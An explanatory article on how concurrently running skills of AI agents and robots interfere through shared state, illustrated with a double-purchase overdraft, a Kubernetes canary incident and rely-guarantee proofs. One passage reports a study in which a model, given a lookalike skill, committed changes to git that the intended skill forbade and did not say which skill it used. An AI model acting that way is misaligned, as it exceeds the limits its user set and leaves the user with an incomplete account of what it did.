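# Interference between skills that run at the same time and share state or resources

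## What a skill's certificate assumes and how a second skill breaks it

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a skill is a reusable unit of behaviour with a start condition and an intended result, such as opening a door or filing an expense claim. Engineers build large systems out of skills, as programmers do with subroutines, because one person can test and repair a small piece alone and others can then use it without looking inside. Two skills interfere when they run at the same time, share state or resources, and one spoils the other's result, although each works by itself. Computer scientists developed much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, for programs that share a computer's memory. It applies again now that AI agents share files, bank accounts, robot arms and sometimes a single language model.

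### Three kinds of skill

A learned skill is a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that picks the next action from what the system observes. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined such skills in a form that later work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) adopted. It calls a skill an option and writes it as ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start, the policy π chooses actions while it runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In the paper's door-opening example, I contains only states in which a door is present, π is a policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and β is the condition for recognising that the door is open.

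A robot routine can have the same structure without any learning, with a programmer writing the controller and deciding where it applies. Sutton and colleagues mention one that docks a mobile robot with its battery charger and is defined only for states in which the charger is within sight. Another moves an arm to a particular joint configuration and stops when the arm is close enough, or when something unexpected has taken it outside the routine's domain.

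The newest kind of skill is a package of instructions for an agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as file editors, databases and web services. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format as a directory containing a file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts alongside. The file opens with a name and a description, followed by instructions. At first, the model sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. When it picks a skill, that skill's instructions enter its context (the text the model works from).

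*SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,512 of 7,577 widely installed skills on the public directory skills.sh consist of a single SKILL.md file. A reader has to find the start condition and the intended result in that file's prose. The format in *ContractSkill* (2026), meant for agents that operate web pages, has separate fields for preconditions, steps, postconditions and termination, and attaches a check to every step.

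### What a certificate states

A certificate is a checked statement about a skill run alone: started where its precondition holds, the skill achieves its postcondition. The usual notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out a logic for proving things about programs. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} skill {Q}

If P is true before the skill starts, and the skill finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. P and Q are statements about the state of the world, such as "the door is closed and within reach" and "the door is open".

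The words "and the skill finishes" matter because the triple covers only runs that end. Hoare's example program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, and he proved that when it stops, x = r + y × q, with a remainder r smaller than y. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the triple is still true.

Zhang and colleagues applied the triple to agent packages. Their tool uses a language model to derive one pair of conditions from a skill's declared intent and another from what its instructions and code actually do, and then compares the two pairs. In one audiobook package, a function joins audio segments into a single file and then deletes every segment, though nothing in the declared intent covers the deletion. The researchers confirmed 763 such defects by hand in 239 of 515 real skills; about four in ten of the defects the tool reported were false alarms. These are faults in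 single skills, but the audiobook function could also break a second skill that was transcribing the same segments. That skill would lose its input, and its author would have had no warning.

For a learned policy, "always" is usually too much to ask, and the certificate becomes a probability. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give each policy π a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F and a time limit T. The requirement is:

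Pr(reach F within T steps, starting from s and following π) ≥ p, for every s in I

The worst entry state therefore sets the value of the certificate. Nobody can compute that worst case exactly in practice, so in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier paper on the same framework, the developer estimates it by running the policy repeatedly from its entry states. In the main example, a robot must cross a labyrinth where touching lava means failure, and each skill crosses one room. If every room on a three-room route has a certificate of 0.98, and each exit is a valid entry to the next room, the whole route succeeds with probability at least 0.94. Certificates are attractive because people can check each skill separately and then reason about the whole system on paper.

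### The assumption that nothing else acts

None of these statements mentions anything else running at the same time. In Hoare's logic, the omission is in the rule for running two pieces of program in sequence. If the first piece ends with a condition R true, and the second needs R at its start, then running both leads from the first piece's precondition to the second's postcondition. R has to stay true between the two pieces, but the rule doesn't require this because nothing could disturb R in a program that runs alone. Hoare listed "parallel execution" among the areas he had not covered.

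Fourteen years later, Jones stated the assumption in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*. An isolated program is one whose environment can be treated as unchanging, so a variable that has been given a value will still have it when the program next reads it. Jones added that programs do not really have the machine to themselves, and that the operating system is responsible for making it appear that they do. Nothing maintains that appearance for a kitchen table, or for a project folder in which several agents are working.

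For learned policies, the assumption is part of the model of the environment. Neary and colleagues, like nearly everyone in reinforcement learning, describe the environment by a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the policy's action. The function doesn't include actions by any other skill. If a second skill moves the furniture while the first one drives, the first no longer operates under the transition function for which its p was estimated. A policy that observes the room at every step may cope with some of these changes, but its p is not evidence that it will. The labyrinth system avoids the problem because its planner runs one skill at a time.

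In an agent package, the assumption is implicit in the plain-English instructions. For example, "Check the balance, then pay" is sound only if the balance doesn't change between the check and the payment.

### Two purchases from one account

An account holds 100. Two skills, A and B, can each buy something for 70. Each skill first reads the balance, then in a second step pays 70 if the balance it read was at least 70, and otherwise stops. Each skill's certificate guarantees that if the balance starts at zero or more, it ends at zero or more, and that if the balance starts at 70 or more, the purchase goes through. When A and B run one after the other, both meet their certificates, because the first pays and leaves 30, and the second reads 30 and stops.

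An interleaving is one possible order in which the steps of several running skills take effect. A and B each have two steps that stay in order, so the four steps have six possible interleavings.

| Order of steps | A reads | B reads | Money spent | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads, A pays, B reads, B declines | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| A reads, B reads, A pays, B pays | 100 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
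| A reads, B reads, B pays, A pays | 100 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| B reads, A reads, A pays, B pays | 100 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| B reads, A reads, B pays, A pays | 100 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| B reads, B pays, A reads, A declines | 30 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

In four of the six, both skills read before either pays, and the account ends at −40. A check of either skill alone would find no mistake. In the second row, A's figure is still right when it pays, and A finishes with 30 in the account, as certified. But B has already read 100 and is about to act on "the balance is at least 70", which was true when B read the balance and is now false because of A's payment. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, identified this gap. After proving each of two processes consistent by itself, he noted that a step of one could falsify an assertion that was true when the other reached it,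 so the proof needs a further part to rule that out.

The fault is harder to see if each skill pays by some other route and then writes the balance it has computed back to the account record. If both skills read 100, both compute 30 and write 30, so the record shows 30 although 140 has gone out. The record shows 30 in all six interleavings, so an auditor who looks only at the final record cannot tell the good runs from the bad ones. The same pattern occurs when two software agents edit a shared document. In the definition in *S-Bus* (2026), which closely fits the write-back case, two agents read the same version of a piece of state, each prepares a change, and both commit against that version, with no fresh read after the first commit. Each change is valid by itself, but one silently overwrites the other.

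The six orders are not equally likely, so four bad ones do not imply a failure rate of two in three. When the read and the payment are microseconds apart, as in an ordinary program, the two skills will nearly always happen to run one after the other, and a test suite can pass for months. Testing every order is impractical too, because there is what Lamport called "an enormous number of possible execution sequences". Two skills of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, and three such skills have more than five trillion.

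Interference is more likely with language-model agents because model inference takes place between an agent's read and its write, and a longer gap gives another process more time to act. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) treats this long delay as what distinguishes these agents from the database transactions that older theory covers. The paper also raises the concern that a database can undo a half-finished transaction, but no one can recall an email or a payment once it has gone out.

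### Channels of interference

The purchases interfere through a number in a record. Other pairs of skills interfere in different ways, and a safeguard against one kind of interference often doesn't prevent another.

The most familiar assumptions are about the values a skill reads. For example, one skill might add up an invoice from a price list while another updates the list. If half the lines use old prices and half use new ones, the total matches no price list that ever existed. Conflicts over written values cause the overwriting already described, as when two agents start from the same draft of a page and the later save wipes out the earlier one. The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes parallel tool calls as relatively safe when they only read, but at risk of race conditions once some of them write.

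Even two skills that only read shared state can interfere by using up a shared resource, such as money, disk space, battery charge or the number of requests a service will accept per minute. According to *HiveMind* (2026), a single session of a coding agent may consume 50,000 to 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text in which providers meter use) over dozens of calls to a model provider. If a call fails partway, the agent typically cannot recover, so the tokens are wasted and files are left half-modified. A skill that exhausts a shared request limit can therefore make another skill fail even if the two have no files in common.

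Skills can interfere through a shared actuator only in machines with bodies. For example, one routine drives a mobile robot towards its charger while another drives it towards the door with a parcel. Each routine's certificate holds when only that routine commands the wheels. When both run, the wheels receive commands from both, and the robot may move back and forth in the middle of the room until its battery is flat.

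*CoAgent* (2026) describes agents that each keep a private context and can observe or change outside files, tables and services only through tool calls. Two such agents can therefore disturb each other's files and records only through tool calls, although they can still use up a request limit that both need for calls to the model itself. Two skills in the same agent can also affect each other through the model context, which contains the text of both. Yan and colleagues tested a skill named checkpoint, which has the model save a handoff note and forbids any change to the state of git, the version control system. With only this skill installed, the model saved the note and committed nothing. When they added a similar skill named checkpoint-2, the model used that one instead, committed the work, and did not say in its reply which skill it had used.

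In that run, the two skills did not conflict over any file, but the presence of a second entry in the model's list was enough to keep checkpoint from running. Yan and colleagues call this substitution and reserve "interference" for runs in which the model uses the installed skill and the result still changes. This report counts both as interference, because a skill's certificate can become useless as well as false. Anything proved about checkpoint was still true in that run, but it didn't help the user.

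### Safety and progress

A certificate can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. Lamport's 1977 paper separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Owicki and Lamport (1982) phrased them as "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually does happen". Liveness is also called progress, the term used from here on. The overdraft is a safety failure that occurs at a specific step, the second payment. A Hoare triple is also a safety property, because it only rules out finishing with the postcondition false.

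Progress can fail without any such step. Suppose we prevent the overdraft by requiring a skill to lock both the account and the shop's order form before it buys. If A locks the account first and B locks the order form first, each waits for the other forever. The balance stays at 100 and nothing bad has happened. Both Hoare triples still hold, for the same reason that the division program's triple holds when y = 0, but the user never gets the goods.

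Skills can also fail to make progress without waiting for each other. Each skill could reread the balance just before it pays and start over if the figure has changed. If the second reading and the payment happen as one indivisible step, no skill can overdraw the account. But a third skill that makes small payments all day may change the balance every time, so the purchase of 70 never goes through even though the account could cover it. Alternatively, the bank may refuse overdrafts. In the four bad interleavings, the second payment then bounces and the balance stays at 30, so a skill that saw a balance of 100 when it started, and was certified to buy, fails to do so. Safeguards of this sort keep the safety promise but can break the progress promise. A guarantee that skills cannot corrupt each other's data therefore doesn't ensure that they finish their tasks, since a skill that never does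 anything also meets it.

The time limit in Neary and colleagues' certificate combines both promises into one number, p. A policy that touches the lava and one that hasn't finished by step T both count as failures, so a second skill can lower p just by standing in the doorway for a while. A deadline lets an observer tell when the promise has been broken, which "eventually" does not, because a slow skill might still finish. But whoever sets T has to guess how long the other skills will delay this one.

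## Conditions under which two skills cannot disturb each other

Two skills cannot interfere if neither affects anything that matters to the other. To make this exact, computer scientists list a skill's footprint, which consists of the set of things it reads and the set it writes. For an ordinary program, both sets can be found from the code. An example in *CIS 307*, a set of Temple University course notes, computes x := u + v and then y := x × w. Its read set is {u, v, x, w} and its write set is {x, y}. The variable x is in both sets because the first line writes it and the second line reads it.

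### Bernstein's conditions

In 1966 Arthur Bernstein gave three conditions under which two pieces of program can run in parallel without any effect on the result. With R for a read set and W for a write set, they are:

W(A) ∩ R(B) = ∅, W(B) ∩ R(A) = ∅, W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅

Two skills cannot disturb each other if neither writes anything the other reads and they never write the same object. Both may read any number of the same objects.

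The proof works by swapping neighbouring steps. In any interleaving, if a step b of skill B comes immediately before a step a of skill A, the two can be exchanged without changing the outcome. Step a reads the same values in either order because b writes nothing that a reads, and b reads the same values because a writes nothing that b reads. Their writes go to different places, so the state after the pair is also the same, and each skill takes the same next step. Repeating the exchange moves all of A's steps before all of B's, in at most m × n exchanges if A has m steps and B has n. Every interleaving therefore has the same outcome as A followed by B and, by the same argument, as B followed by A.

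The two purchases from one account fail all three conditions, since the balance is in both read sets and both write sets.

A skill's certificate can mention state that the skill never reads or writes. Suppose skill A tidies a desk, and its certificate says that if the window is shut at the start, it is shut at the end. A never looks at the window, but skill B opens it while A is running. A's postcondition is then false when A ends, even though the two skills' footprints don't overlap. To prevent this, A's read set has to include everything that its precondition and postcondition mention.

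The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Temple University points out that two activities that break them may still give the same result in every order. *All for One and One for All* (2025), a paper on proving parallel programs correct, covers one such case, the priority write, which replaces the number in a shared cell only if the new number is larger. If three tasks write 5, 9 and 2 to a cell that holds 0, the cell ends at 9 whatever the order. But a task that read the cell while the others were writing could see 0, 2, 5 or 9. The paper's type system therefore keeps the cell in either a write phase or a read phase, and a program can switch it from reading to writing only when no parallel task is still using it. Deposits into an account behave like priority writes, but purchases don't, because each purchase first reads the balance and then acts on what it read.

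### Planned actions and factored policies

Automated planners, programs that search for actions that will reach a goal, need a similar test to decide which actions can share a time slot. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst published in the mid-1990s, marks two actions as mutually exclusive if one deletes a precondition of the other or a fact that the other makes true. If preconditions are treated as reads and effects as writes, this is close to Bernstein's test, but looser because two actions may both make the same fact true.

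PDDL 2.1, a language for describing planning problems that Maria Fox and Derek Long published in 2003, extends the idea to numbers and to actions that take time, called durative actions. Two simultaneous actions may change the same quantity only if both do so by adding or subtracting, and neither may read a quantity that the other changes. A durative action can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout, and effects at either end. To boil an egg, for example, a robot needs a free burner at the start and a pan that stays on the burner throughout, and the egg is cooked at the end. PDDL 2.1 treats the two ends as separate instantaneous actions, applies the exclusion test to whatever happens at the same instant, and requires the "throughout" condition to hold in between. A second robot may therefore salt the water while the egg boils but may not remove the pan.

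PDDL 2.1 enforces only the conditions that the modeller wrote. Suppose an account holds 100, and each of two purchases is a durative action that requires a balance of at least 70 at its start and subtracts 70 at its end. A plan in which both purchases start before either ends is valid, and it leaves the account at −40. If the modeller also requires a balance of at least 70 at the end, the plan becomes invalid, because only 30 remains after the first payment.

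In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill proved a version of this result for policies. They describe Toast, a simulated short-order cook that makes an omelette, pancakes and toast at overlapping times without storing a plan. They model the state of the kitchen as a list of components, one for each object. A binding ties a general policy, such as one for cooking an egg, to particular components, such as a specific egg and pan. Two bindings are independent if they share no components. An interleaving is a rule that decides which of the two policies acts at each moment, and it is fair if both policies always get another turn within a finite number of steps.

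The lemma assumes that each policy alone reaches its goal and stays there. If the bindings are independent and the interleaving is fair, the combined run also reaches both goals and stays there. The proof follows only the components that belong to one policy, such as the egg policy. When that policy runs alone, these components pass through a series of states s₀, s₁, … , sₙ. In the interleaved run they pass through the same states in the same order, with some repeated while the toast policy acts. The egg policy cannot cause any other state, because it does the same thing from a given state as it does when alone. The toast policy cannot either, because the bindings are independent and so it never changes the egg policy's components. Fairness ensures that the egg policy eventually takes all n of its steps.

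The first half of that argument holds only because a bound policy reads nothing except its own components. Agre and Horswill's summary, "two policies can't possibly interfere if they alter distinct state components," is looser than their proof, because a policy that alters only its own components can still go wrong if it reads another policy's.

The lemma also assumes that nothing changes unless a policy acts. A real egg keeps cooking while the cook butters toast, so a fair interleaving can still burn it. Agre and Horswill assume that doing nothing is always an available action, and they warn that this assumption is not trivial. Shared tools are another limit, because the bindings overlap if both dishes need the same whisk. Most tools are free again within moments, but burners and bowls stay in use for a long time, and cooks mostly solve that by owning enough of them.

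### Disjoint writes are not enough

Developers of agent systems often rely on the third of Bernstein's conditions alone. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, prompts the agents in a team to work on sets of files that don't overlap. *CoAgent* (Lyu and colleagues) reports measurements from a run that followed this rule and still ended badly.

The agents worked in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. Each application has a deployment, a record of which program image to run and how many copies. A faulty rollout had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) on a wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for geo, a trial version that would later take a small share of live traffic. Its instructions were to read geo's current image and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

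A first listed the deployments and found the three bad ones. At 4.5 seconds B read geo's image, which was still bad, and at 6.1 seconds it created geo-canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three deployments on its list. Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the bad image. A's closing check listed the new deployment, but A judged it outside the incident. Nothing raised an alarm, because geo-canary had no running copies until the release window.

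| Bernstein's condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No object written by both | A wrote to geo, profile and reservation; B wrote only geo-canary | Yes |
| A writes nothing that B reads | A replaced geo's image after B had copied it | No |
| B writes nothing that A reads | B added geo-canary to the deployments that A had searched | No, if A's read set includes the list itself |

The conflict in the last row is easy to miss because geo-canary did not exist when A ran its search. A read set built from the returned names would omit it, so the check would find no overlap and pass. Database researchers call such an object a phantom. To catch it, a footprint must include the search condition, here "all deployments in this part of the cluster", as well as the results, and the check must count any creation or deletion in that range as a write to it.

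The breaches in the last two rows together caused the damage. Two operations conflict if they access the same variable and at least one of them writes it, a definition that *Automated Synthesis of Distributed Controllers* (2015) takes from database theory. A concurrent run is conflict-serializable if we can reorder it into a serial run without changing the order of any conflicting pair. B read geo's image before A replaced it, so B must come first in any equivalent serial run. But A listed the deployments before B added one, so A must also come first. No serial order meets both requirements, so the run is not conflict-serializable. Either serial order would have left the canary on the good image, because B would have copied the repaired image if A had run first, and A's search would have found the canary if B had run first.

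If A's job had instead been to repair three named deployments, with no search, the same ending would match a serial run of B followed by A, and the canary would still be on the bad image. Serializability only guarantees a result that some order of the skills could have produced. If that order is bad, someone has to impose a better one.

Giving each agent a private copy and merging the copies afterwards doesn't prevent interference either. *Resource separation in dynamic logic of propositional assignments* (2021) gives an example with two facts, p and q, both initially true. One program makes p false and then tests that q is true, while the other makes q false and then tests that p is true. If each works from the original state, both tests succeed. The logic can then merge their changes without conflict because they write to different variables, and both facts end up false. No interleaving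 could produce this result, because each test would have to run before the other program's write, but each program writes before it tests. The paper's logic rules this out by barring each program from reading a variable that the other can write.

### Where an agent's footprint comes from

All of this assumes that we know the footprints. A compiler can work them out for x := u + v, but an agent decides what to read while it works and often reads widely, for instance by searching a whole code repository. We can look for its footprint in the tools it calls, its own account of what it used, and the traffic between it and the shared state.

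In the system built by Lyu and colleagues, each tool's author declares its footprint, meaning the objects it reads and writes, because the arguments of a call don't show everything the call will do. For example, one command to a Kubernetes cluster can set off a chain of automatic changes. Each tool has a fixed form with slots for object names, and the system builds the request from those slots, which keeps the call within its declaration. The objects are arranged in a tree that can include abstract ones, such as a whole cluster, so a tool can declare a search as a read of the group.

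A general command line has no such declaration, and agents use it for almost everything, so the system bars working agents from it. A second agent, which can read the target system but not change it, builds declared tools on request. In a test with 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, the system started with no tools and ended with 25, half of them in place after 13 tasks. The approach looks practical, but it relies on accurate declarations. If the tool-building agent leaves an object out of a tool's footprint, every later check on that tool can pass when it should fail.

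*S-Bus*, by Sajjad Khan, reconstructs each agent's read set from its requests to a server, which stores shared text in named pieces with version numbers. Each time an agent fetches a piece, the server logs the name and version. When the agent saves its own piece, the server checks whether anything else the agent has fetched has since changed. If so, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to fetch again and redo its work. In Khan's example, two agents write a database migration and its tests from a PostgreSQL schema while a third switches the schema to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would save work for the wrong database with no error.

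Khan tested the check with four agents designing a data pipeline, each writing one component and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves were based on at least one outdated component, compared with none of 638 with it on. The zero is expected because the server refuses exactly such saves. The 590 is more informative because it shows how often agents in this arrangement would act on outdated text. The check also added considerable overhead, with about 15 refusals in each trial of 16 saves. In a harsher test, agents competed for the same pieces on S-Bus and two established databases. The three systems refused 427,308 of 472,750 attempted saves and accepted no corrupted ones. The paper's summary table mislabels the 427,308 refusals as commits.

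Khan's pipeline test did not measure whether stale reads spoil the final work. In 600 other trials, in which each agent again had its own piece, a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check. Khan had not validated the model's judgments against those of human readers. Still, the result fits the general pattern that breaking a Bernstein condition makes damage possible, though it often doesn't occur.

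The log records only fetches. Across 8,400 logged steps, Khan counted 128,622 reads of shared pieces, and only 26.1% were fetches in the same step. In the rest, the agent mentioned a piece it had not just fetched, relying on text already in its context. Khan matched mentions by exact name, which misses paraphrases, so the share of reads with no fetch in the same step is probably larger. If the server keeps each agent's log for the whole session, earlier fetches cover 99.8% of the pieces that agents reported using.

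Those reports are a weak measure of what an agent used. When Khan had agents list the pieces they had used at each step, they named an average of 2.33 of the four available. On a sample of 400 pairings of a step with a piece, a second language model judged 32% of the agents' claims to be unfounded, and a human annotator judged 49% to be. Over-reporting is the safer error because it only causes an unnecessary refusal, while omitting a piece the agent used could let a stale save through.

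S-Bus does not track searches, and a check of this kind would have allowed the canary run. When B created geo-canary at 6.1 seconds, geo's image had not yet changed, so B's log was current. When A made its repairs at 8.2 seconds, none of the deployments on its list had changed. The check would have stopped A only if the list itself had a version number. A would then have had to search again and would have found the canary.

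### Checking every assertion against every action

Footprints show that two skills touch the same thing, but not whether the contact does harm. Susan Owicki, in her doctoral thesis of 1975 at Cornell, and then with her supervisor David Gries, developed a finer test that looks at what each skill relies on. (In information security, "noninterference" means something else, namely that the secret actions of some users make no difference to what others can observe.)

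The method starts from a proof of each skill alone, written out with an assertion before the first action, between each pair of actions and after the last. An assertion is a statement about the state that has to be true whenever the skill is at that point. We then take each assertion of one skill and each action of the other and ask: if the assertion is true, and the action's own precondition is true, is the assertion still true after the action? In Hoare's notation, for an assertion p and an action T:

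{p and pre(T)} T {p}

An assertion is called stable if no action of the other skills can make it false. If every assertion in the proofs of two skills is stable, the proofs are interference-free, and the two skills running together achieve both postconditions.

Skill A's proof that a purchase never leaves the balance below zero needs three assertions. In them, "A's figure" means the balance that A read. The table shows what happens to each assertion when skill B acts.

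| A's assertion | B reads the balance | B pays if its figure allows |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading: balance ≥ 0 | Still true | Still true |
| Between reading and paying: balance ≥ 0, and if A's figure is at least 70, so is the balance | Still true | Can become false |
| After paying: balance ≥ 0 | Still true | Still true |

A's middle assertion becomes false if B pays after both skills have read 100. This reveals the overdraft without running either skill. The entries for "balance ≥ 0" pass only under B's middle assertion, that B never pays more than the account holds. A's payment can make that assertion false in the same way, so neither proof is valid.

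To repair this, a programmer can mark a group of steps as indivisible, as Owicki and Gries allow. Assertions inside the group need no check because no other skill can act there. If reading the balance and paying become one step, the assertion between them no longer needs a check, and the remaining ones are stable. An agent would need a tool that, in one call to the bank, pays only if the balance covers the price. The certificate's other guarantee, that the purchase goes through, still fails because it depends on "balance ≥ 70", which the other skill's payment makes false.

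Some pairs that break Bernstein's conditions pass this test. For example, if B instead deposits 50, it writes the balance, which A reads, so the footprints conflict. But a deposit can't make A's middle assertion false, because it only raises the balance. The stronger assertion "A's figure equals the balance" is also true after A reads, but the deposit would make it false, and A doesn't need an assertion that strong. People who use the method spend much of their effort finding the weakest assertion that is still enough for the proof.

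The method also detects the phantom in the canary example without any list of objects. After its search, agent A relies on the statement "every deployment with the bad image is on my list", which becomes false when B creates geo-canary from the bad image. B relies on "the image I copied is geo's current image", which A's repair makes false. But someone has to write these statements down, and an agent's instructions seldom contain them.

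If one skill has m assertions and the other has n actions, checking in that direction takes m × n checks. Each purchase has three assertions and two actions, so the pair needs six checks in each direction, or twelve in total. Two skills of ten steps each need 220 checks and three such skills need 660, a tiny fraction of the number of interleavings. Each check is a small proof that covers all states at once, so finding interference doesn't depend on a test happening to run the steps in a harmful order.

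Sometimes the assertions a proof needs cannot be written using only the program's own variables. Suppose two skills, A and B, each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0, and we want to prove that it ends at 2. When the counter is 1, we cannot tell from the state which skill has acted, so A's assertions cannot express what A has added and what is still to be added. (We could tell if one skill added 1 and the other 2.) Owicki and Gries solve this with auxiliary variables, which exist only in the proof. Here we add doneA and doneB, both initially 0, and each skill sets its own to 1 in the same indivisible step as its addition. The assertion "counter = doneA + doneB" is then true throughout, and both variables are 1 at the end, so the counter is 2. The program never reads the auxiliary variables, so the result still holds after we delete them.

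The proof holds only if the steps it treats as indivisible really are. If "add 1" is a read followed by a write, one skill's addition can overwrite the other's, and a proof that treated the addition as one step does not cover that run. The same applies to a tool call that sets off further changes after it returns. The basic result is a safety property and does not rule out deadlock, in which skills wait for each other forever, so Owicki and Gries gave separate conditions for ruling it out.

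The larger difficulty is that the checks need every action of the other skill, with its precondition, and not just its certificate. For example, a skill might withdraw 70 to test a payment route and put the money back a moment later. The balance ends where it started, as its certificate records, but A's middle assertion may be false while the money is out. Only the skill's full text shows this. If its author later changes one internal step, every proof checked against the skill has to be checked again, even if the certificate stays the same.

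Learned policies usually have no such text, because a neural network doesn't come as a list of actions with preconditions. An agent package has a text, but it is prose, and the model chooses its actions as it goes. The number of pairs is also daunting, since the 7,577 widely installed skills that Zhang and colleagues counted on one public directory make about 29 million pairs, and their authors mostly don't know each other. Jones's alternative was to have each author state in advance which outside changes the skill tolerates and which changes it may make itself, so that others can check against the statement instead of the code.

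## Stating what each skill tolerates and what it promises: rely-guarantee reasoning

Jones used a relation on states in place of the other skill's text. A relation is a set of pairs, each containing the state before a change and the state after it. If b is the balance before a change and b′ the balance after it, then b′ ≥ b describes all changes that do not lower the balance, whoever makes them. One such formula can stand for a skill of any length.

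A rely-guarantee specification has four parts, written (P, R, G, Q). P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of the Hoare triple. R, the rely condition, is the set of changes others may make while the skill runs. G, the guarantee condition, is the set of changes the skill's own steps may make. According to Wickerson's lecture slides, *Rely-Guarantee*, a skill meets the specification if, whenever the starting state satisfies P and every change by others is in R, every change by the skill is in G and any state in which it finishes satisfies Q. G applies from the first step, even if the skill never finishes, whereas Q applies only at the end.

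### What the author of one skill has to prove

For a skill that consists of a single indivisible step, the author proves four things:

1. The step, run alone from a state in P, ends in a state in Q. This is the old Hoare triple.
2. P is stable under R, so if P is true and someone else makes a change that R allows, P is still true.
3. Q is stable under R in the same sense.
4. Every change that the step can make from a state in P lies in G.

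A longer skill needs the same proofs at each step, and the assertion between two steps serves as the Q of the first and the P of the second. Owicki and Gries checked every assertion against every action of the other skill, but here the skill's author checks every assertion against R and never needs to see the other skill.

The first assertion that comes to mind is often unstable. In one of Wickerson's examples, a program adds 1 to x while others may subtract 1 at any time. Alone, the program takes x = 2 to x = 3. A subtraction makes either assertion false, so he weakens them to x ≤ 2 and x ≤ 3, which are stable. Weakening does not always produce a useful assertion. Suppose others may add 1 to x, and the author wants to use x ≠ 0. Since x could be −1 and rise to 0, the only stable assertion that follows from x ≠ 0 is "true", which carries no information. The author can strengthen the assertion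 to x > 0 instead, which is stable, but must then prove that x > 0 at that point.

### Running two specified skills together

Suppose skill A meets (P₁, R₁, G₁, Q₁) and skill B meets (P₂, R₂, G₂, Q₂). The rule for parallel composition has two side conditions:

- G₁ implies R₂: every change that A may make is one that B tolerates.
- G₂ implies R₁: every change that B may make is one that A tolerates.

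If skills A and B each meet their own specifications, with G₁ contained in R₂ and G₂ contained in R₁, the pair meets the specification (P₁ and P₂, R₁ and R₂, G₁ or G₂, Q₁ and Q₂). Both preconditions must be true at the start, and both postconditions are true once both skills have finished. Any third party must make only changes that both skills tolerate, and must expect changes from either of them. If A finishes first, B's remaining steps cannot make Q₁ false, because they lie in G₂, and hence in R₁, and Q₁ is stable under R₁. The pair's specification has the same four parts as each skill's, so a third skill can be added by the same rule.

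The skill that withdraws 70 to test a payment route and later puts it back has the same Hoare triple as a skill that does nothing, but its guarantee condition must now declare the withdrawal by allowing a fall of 70. An author who relies on b′ ≥ b can therefore see the conflict without reading the code. If the withdrawing skill's author later rewrites its internal steps and the new version still meets the same four-part specification, nobody else has to recheck anything.

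With n skills there are n × (n − 1) implications to check, or about 57 million for the 7,577 widely installed packages on skills.sh. A platform could avoid most of these checks by publishing one common condition C. If every guarantee condition implies C, and C implies every rely condition, then every guarantee condition implies every rely condition. This takes two checks per skill, or about 15,000 in total. C is hard to find because it must be weak enough for the most disruptive skill to promise and strong enough for the most sensitive one to rely on.

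### The two purchases again

In the two purchases from an account that holds 100, A's proof depends on its middle assertion that the balance is at least 0 and, if A's figure is at least 70, the balance is also at least 70. Each skill's figure is private, so every condition below also forbids changing another skill's private fields.

The natural rely condition is that the balance does not fall:

R₁: b′ ≥ b

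A's proof then works. Before A reads, b ≥ 0, and a balance that doesn't fall stays at or above zero. Reading makes A's figure equal to the balance, so if the figure is at least 70, the balance is too, and it stays there however long A takes to pay. The payment leaves at least 0. A's own steps either leave the balance alone or lower it by 70 without going below zero:

G₁: b′ = b, or b′ = b − 70 with b′ ≥ 0

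B has the same conditions. For A and B to run together, G₂ must imply R₁, and it doesn't, because G₂ allows the balance to fall from 100 to 30 and R₁ forbids that. B cannot promise "the balance does not fall", because B exists to make payments. A skill that only made deposits could run beside A, since its guarantee condition would be R₁.

Jones returned to this kind of gap four decades later. In *Handling expression evaluation under interference*, Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) consider a program that tests whether v ≤ w and then acts on the answer. Another thread may make v larger than w before the action starts. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke rule this out with a rely condition that v does not rise and w does not fall. If v is the price and w the balance, A also needs the price not to rise, which the example has so far assumed.

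The other repair closes the gap between test and payment, so that A has nothing to rely on there. Suppose the bank offers one indivisible operation, which pays 70 if the balance is at least 70 and otherwise pays nothing, and which records "bought" or "declined" in a private field of the skill that called it. Each skill is now a single step, and one formula can serve as R₁, G₁, R₂ and G₂:

if b ≥ 0, then b′ ≥ 0

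P is "b ≥ 0", and Q is "b ≥ 0, and the outcome is bought or declined". The four proofs are short:

1. If the balance is at least 70, the step leaves at least 0 and records "bought". If it is between 0 and 69, the step leaves it alone and records "declined". Q is true in both cases.
2. P is stable, because the rely condition keeps a non-negative balance non-negative.
3. Q is stable for the same reason, and because nobody else may change the recorded outcome.
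4. The two cases in the first proof also show that the step never takes a non-negative balance below zero, so it lies within the guarantee condition.

Both side conditions now hold, because each requires only that a formula imply itself. A and B can therefore run together in any order without overdrawing the account. But A can no longer promise that it will buy, only that it will either buy or decline.

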